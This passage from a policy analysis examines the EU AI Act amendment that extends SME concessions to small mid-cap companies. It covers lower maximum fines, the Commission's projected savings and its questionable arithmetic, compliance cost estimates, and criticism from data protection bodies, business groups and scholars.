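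| Incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million | €1 million | €1 million |

For nearly all SMCs, the percentage is lower than the fixed sum, because 3% of turnover reaches €15 million only when turnover reaches €500 million. A company with turnover above that can still be an SMC if its balance sheet is small enough, and its maximum fine is then €15 million.

### Why the exclusion of prohibited practices matters

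Because of the exclusion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice still rises sharply when an SME becomes an SMC. If a company with a turnover of €45 million grows from 240 to 260 staff, its maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties stays at €1.35 million. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice rises from €3.15 million to €35 million, more than three-quarters of its annual turnover.

Legislators did not explain the exclusion in the recitals, beyond a general statement that relief for SMCs must safeguard the level of protection. A likely reason is that relief is justified by the cost of compliance, and refraining from, say, scoring people on their social behaviour costs a company little. That reasoning is weaker for one of the newest bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.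 The ban can also apply to a provider that never intended such images, if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates them and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A 300-person company with a general image generator therefore has to pay for filters and monitoring, and it faces the €35 million maximum fine if they are inadequate.

These are maximum amounts, and the actual fine may be much lower. Authorities must consider how serious the infringement was, whether it was intentional and how large the company is. The amendment also requires member states to take the economic viability of SMCs into account when they impose penalties, as they already had to for SMEs. This applies to prohibited practices too, so an authority would struggle to justify fining an SMC €35 million for a minor infringement if the fine would bankrupt it.

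### Which companies and fines the lower limits cover

The lower maximum fines cover more companies than the other concessions because they are not restricted to providers. A 50-person recruitment agency that misuses a high-risk tool it bought also benefits. The lower maximums also matter before the high-risk duties start, because many of the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since August 2026.

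The same limits apply when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, imposes the fine. But the AI Office can also demand daily payments from a company that ignores its orders. On the most natural reading of the text, these can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €13,700 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €100 million. At that rate, the payments would exceed the €3 million maximum fine for the infringement itself after about seven months. The amendment does not lower the cap on these payments for SMEs or SMCs.

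Small developers of general-purpose models also get no concession on fines for breaching their duties as model providers. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for companies of every size. A 30-person company that trains its own language model and builds a recruitment tool on it could therefore face a maximum fine of €15 million for an infringement involving the model, but a small fraction of that for one involving the tool.

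## Competitiveness or loopholes: the arguments and the evidence

The Commission presented its proposal as a way to make European companies more competitive by cutting their compliance costs. It projected savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year from the whole proposal, but less than 1% of that would come from extending relief to SMCs. Data protection authorities objected that a company's size is a poor indicator of the harm its AI can do, while some business groups and scholars found the relief too limited to matter.

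### How much the mid-cap relief saves

The projected savings come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal:

| Measure in the proposal | Projected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68–204 million |
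| Moving supervision of some systems to the AI Office (saves public money) | €3.7 million |
| Extending SME relief to SMCs | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | €0.15 million |

To estimate the savings for SMCs, the Commission started from an earlier estimate that documentation and information duties cost about €8,000 per high-risk system. It assumed that relief would cut this by 25%, or €2,000, and multiplied the result by 1,250 companies. It called the 25% conservative but did not derive it from any data, and the simplified form that is supposed to produce the saving does not yet exist.

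The figure of 1,250 companies is also an assumption, and the arithmetic behind it seems to be wrong. The Commission started with 38,000 SMCs and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk requirements apply to 10% of the developers. Those steps give about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million. Even using 15% in the last step, the top of the Commission's range, gives under 800 companies. Without the 41% step the calculation gives 1,267, so the Commission may have left that step out.

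The Commission had little direct evidence because the high-risk duties had not started. In September 2025 it surveyed companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. It reported that about half came from companies with more than 750 staff and the rest from companies with fewer than 250. None came from companies with 250 to 750 staff, the size range of most small mid-caps (SMCs).

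The two largest items are uncertain as well. The saving from the delay rests on the same survey, in which companies estimated how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. The Commission used an average increase of 34%, which is the figure one gets by taking the middle of each answer range, treating "over 80%" as 80%, and counting the 40% of respondents who gave no estimate as zero. It also listed the saving as recurring, although the delay is temporary. For the largest item, AI literacy, the Commission calculated what companies would save if the duty disappeared. According to ACT, a trade association for app developers and other small technology companies, the adopted law keeps a softer duty to take reasonable measures, so companies may not get all of that saving.

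The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which would have compared alternative policies. It argued in the proposal that the amendments were technical and left "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) pointed out that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. The Commission had choices about SMCs, including which concessions to extend and where to set the size limit. Legislators later made some of those choices differently, for example by restoring the ownership condition for simplified quality systems.

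### What compliance costs in the first place

ACT welcomed the relief for SMCs, but argued that delaying a deadline does not reduce the cost of complying once the duties apply. It put the cost for a single high-risk product in the "hundreds of thousands of euros" and attributed this figure to European Commission assessments. The Commission, citing its 2021 impact assessment, gives a far lower figure of at most about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

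The gap probably depends on whether a company already has a quality management system. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), a background study for that impact assessment, estimated that meeting the product requirements would cost about €29,000 per system. This included about €8,000 for documentation and information, the figure the Commission reused in 2025. But the study put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A medical-device maker that already runs such a system could end up near the Commission's figure, and a software company without one could end up near ACT's.

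These estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft and its standards did not exist, so they are more useful for comparing the sizes of the costs than for estimating current prices. If the proportions are roughly right, SMCs got relief on one of the smaller costs. A saving of €2,000 is less than 1% of the first-year cost for a company that has to build a quality system, and SMCs did not get the simplified quality-system elements that independent SMEs did.

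ACT is right that the delay leaves the basic cost unchanged. But standards could make compliance cheaper, since a provider that follows them does not have to work out its own way of meeting each requirement and, in some cases, can avoid an outside assessment. Whether the delay saves money therefore depends on the standards being ready by the new dates.

### Do size limits discourage growth?

A company with 249 staff might hesitate to hire if the next employee brought extra duties. The best-known evidence that companies behave this way comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. At that size a firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, for example, and dismissing a group of workers became harder.

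Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. In most economies, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France firms clustered just below 50 employees and there were unusually few just above. The economists used a model in which better managers run larger firms to work out how heavy a burden would produce this pattern. They found that the labour laws that apply from 50 employees acted like a 2.3% tax on labour. The cost to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages were slow to adjust, and 1.3% if they could fall freely.

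The study is good evidence that a size limit can keep companies small. Its cost estimates depend on the model used, and some firms may have under-reported their staff rather than stopped hiring. The results are also hard to apply to the AI Act, because the French laws applied to every employer above the limit, while the AI Act's product duties apply only to companies with high-risk AI.

The amounts are also very different. A company with 250 staff who cost €50,000 each has a payroll of €12.5 million. A burden on the French scale would cost it €287,500 a year. The documentation relief it would lose by outgrowing SME status is worth about €2,000 per system on the Commission's estimate, or 0.016% of payroll. Few managers would turn down a useful employee to save that amount. The higher maximum fines are a more plausible deterrent, at least for a company that is unsure whether it complies.

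Mid-caps usually grow faster than SMEs, so regulation does not appear to have stunted their growth. However, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) reports that mid-caps interviewed for an earlier study named regulation as one of their main difficulties, alongside finding employees and supply chain disruptions. It also cites a European Investment Bank report which found that mid-caps were more likely to invest than either SMEs or large firms, though that report used a wider category of companies with 250 to 3,000 employees.

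Under the new small mid-cap (SMC) category, a company now keeps the simplified technical file and most of the lower fines until it outgrows the SMC limits, but it still loses most other concessions when it stops being an SME. EU state aid rules already had a mid-cap category with a limit of 499 staff. The Commission set the SMC limit at 750 to reach more companies and help them grow, reasons that had little to do with compliance costs.

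Still, losing relief at 750 staff harms a company less than losing the same relief at 250. Under the 2024 Act, when an SME with a turnover of €50 million grew past 250 staff, its maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties rose from €1.5 million to €15 million, or 30% of turnover. When an SMC with a turnover of €150 million grows past 750 staff, its maximum fine now rises from €4.5 million to €15 million, or 10% of turnover. Fixed compliance costs also take up a smaller share of the larger company's turnover.

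### Company size and potential harm

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reviewed the proposal in January 2026. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supported less paperwork as long as it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

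The EDPB and EDPS were more critical of the relief for SMCs. *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, reports their objection that headcount and company size are poor measures of potential harm, and links this objection to the lower fines. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, their reason is that AI is scalable and can act autonomously, so company size may not be decisive for the risk. The consumer organisation BEUC also listed the SMC extension among its concerns, according to Niestadt. Digital-rights and other civil society groups focused more on other parts of the proposal, and wrote to legislators in February 2026 to defend the registration duty.

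To illustrate the objection, suppose a 300-person company sells a CV-screening tool to 500 employers, each of which receives 10,000 applications a year. A flaw in the tool could affect five million applications a year. A multinational that builds a similar tool for its own recruitment might screen only 200,000. Only the smaller company would get the relief, even though its product could do far more harm.

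The European Commission had already argued in the proposal that the amendments do not change which systems the Act regulates or the substantive requirements for them. That is true of the SMC measures. The CV-screening company must still test for bias as thoroughly as the multinational. But the requirements protect people only if companies follow them, which depends partly on documentation, supervision and fines.

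Simplified documentation is the least worrying of these relief measures, because the file must still cover every item in Annex IV. Short answers could hide weak testing, and the seriousness of that risk will depend on how the Commission designs the form.

Small mid-caps (SMCs) are not exempt from inspections or from reporting serious incidents. However, many governments told the European Commission that they lacked the money and specialists to oversee AI. An authority with few experts has to rely more on companies' own documentation, so less detailed documentation affects supervision more than the legal text suggests.

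The plan to end registration for systems that providers consider exempt was a bigger threat to supervision, and it would have applied to companies of every size. The EDPB and EDPS warned that it would encourage providers to claim the exemption without proper analysis. The Commission itself estimated that registration takes about two and a half hours and costs a company €100. Legislators eventually kept a simplified registration duty.

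The Commission's argument is weakest on fines. Suppose a company with a turnover of €100 million could save €300,000 by skipping its bias tests, and sees a 5% chance that an authority will catch it and impose the maximum fine. The expected fine was €750,000 under the 2024 Act but is €150,000 under the amended Act, which is less than the company would save. Authorities seldom impose the maximum, and they can also order a company to withdraw its product, which may hurt it more than a fine. But the example shows how a lower maximum can weaken compliance even when the requirements stay the same.

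The lower fines can reasonably be defended on the grounds that SMCs now face the same maximum for these infringements as most large companies, 3% of turnover. The old fixed sum of €15 million was 15% of turnover for the company in the example. If a fine deters by how much it hurts the company, the new rule treats SMCs and multinationals alike. But turnover is the wrong measure for companies of any size if fines should reflect the number of people harmed. Legislators kept the full maximum fines for SMCs that engage in prohibited practices, which suggests that they accepted the critics' argument in the most serious cases.

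The objection also applies to relief for SMEs, which most critics seem not to oppose. A ten-person company can sell a tool that affects millions of people, and the 2024 Act already gave such companies simpler documents and lower fines. Critics who accept relief for SMEs but reject it for SMCs need another reason, and the best one is that a company with 700 staff can usually afford a compliance department. This argument concerns a company's resources rather than the risk its products pose. It is strong against lower fines but weaker against a shorter form, because a company using the form is still subject to every test.

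### Do mid-caps crowd out smaller companies?

SMEunited, the umbrella group for national associations of small businesses, feared that the new category would draw attention and funds away from the smallest companies. If policymakers can meet a target for "smaller companies" by helping firms with 700 staff, they have less reason to design measures for the smallest ones.

The European Commission estimates that the EU has about 38,000 SMCs, which seem too few to crowd out its roughly 26 million SMEs. It started with researchers' estimates, based on a commercial database, of about 31,000 firms with 250 to 499 staff and 18,000 with 500 to 1,499, then assumed that 35–40% of the second group had fewer than 750. Because this method uses only staff numbers, it includes firms whose finances exceed the SMC limits and misses firms with fewer than 250 staff whose finances are too large for an SME. About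 2,300 of the SMCs are in the digital sector and 800 in health.

Nobody appears to have counted the SMCs that provide high-risk AI. The best available guesses are the 1,250 that the European Commission published and the roughly 520 that its assumptions imply. By the same method, the Commission estimated that about 7,000 small and medium-sized companies, excluding microenterprises, have to meet the high-risk requirements. That would be between 6 and 14 for every SMC that provides high-risk AI.

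There are so few SMCs that dilution is a limited danger under the AI Act. It can hardly arise for several concessions, since a simplified file for one company takes nothing away from another. SMCs did not get the reduced fees or the priority in national sandboxes, but they would compete with SMEs for priority in the AI Office's sandbox if it opens. The Commission also has to design one simplified form for both groups, and larger companies have more staff to send to consultations about it. SMEunited's fear applies more to public funding, which the AI Act's relief does not distribute.

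SMEunited's public response to the AI proposal was mostly about the delay. EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025) quotes SMEunited's president, Petri Salminen, who welcomed the delay because small companies need clear rules and suitable tools before they start work on compliance. The European Digital SME Alliance called the proposal a step forward, but said simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. According to Niestadt, the Alliance asked for public procurement to favour European suppliers.

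### "More cosmetic than real"

Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that, by July 2026, industry found the EU's wider effort to cut digital regulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo made the opposite complaint to that of the data protection authorities, calling the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

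Raposo criticises the whole amendment and mentions SMCs only in connection with the AI Office's sandbox. She argues that the Act's main problems come from its design. The standards are unfinished and must suit fields as different as healthcare and policing. Few notified bodies can carry out assessments under several laws at once. Sandboxes offer companies little in return for close scrutiny, since participants remain liable for damage and get no tax relief. A start-up that does not know which assessment procedure applies to it may be just as unsure after the delay. In her view, this uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, similarly observed that the largest companies are often best able to absorb compliance costs.

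What small companies told the Commission mostly supports her. The European Commission asked a panel of SMEs about their difficulties with the AI Act:

| Main difficulty | Share of SMEs |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules apply | 30% |
| Access to standards, guidance or other compliance tools | 18% |
| Uncertainty about which authority is responsible | 13% |
| Lack of resources | 12% |
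| Bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures | 8% |

A shorter form mainly helps with the last two. The panel was small, with 106 responses to a questionnaire that also covered other digital laws. It included no SMCs, though larger companies gave similar answers. In the Commission's survey of early adopters, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance.

The lower fines are more than cosmetic, since they cut the maximum by 80% for an SMC with a turnover of €100 million. The paperwork relief is closer to cosmetic, at least until the Commission publishes the form. The delay could still help if standards and guidance arrive well before December 2027. If they don't, small providers will face the same questions as in 2026, but with the duties in force.
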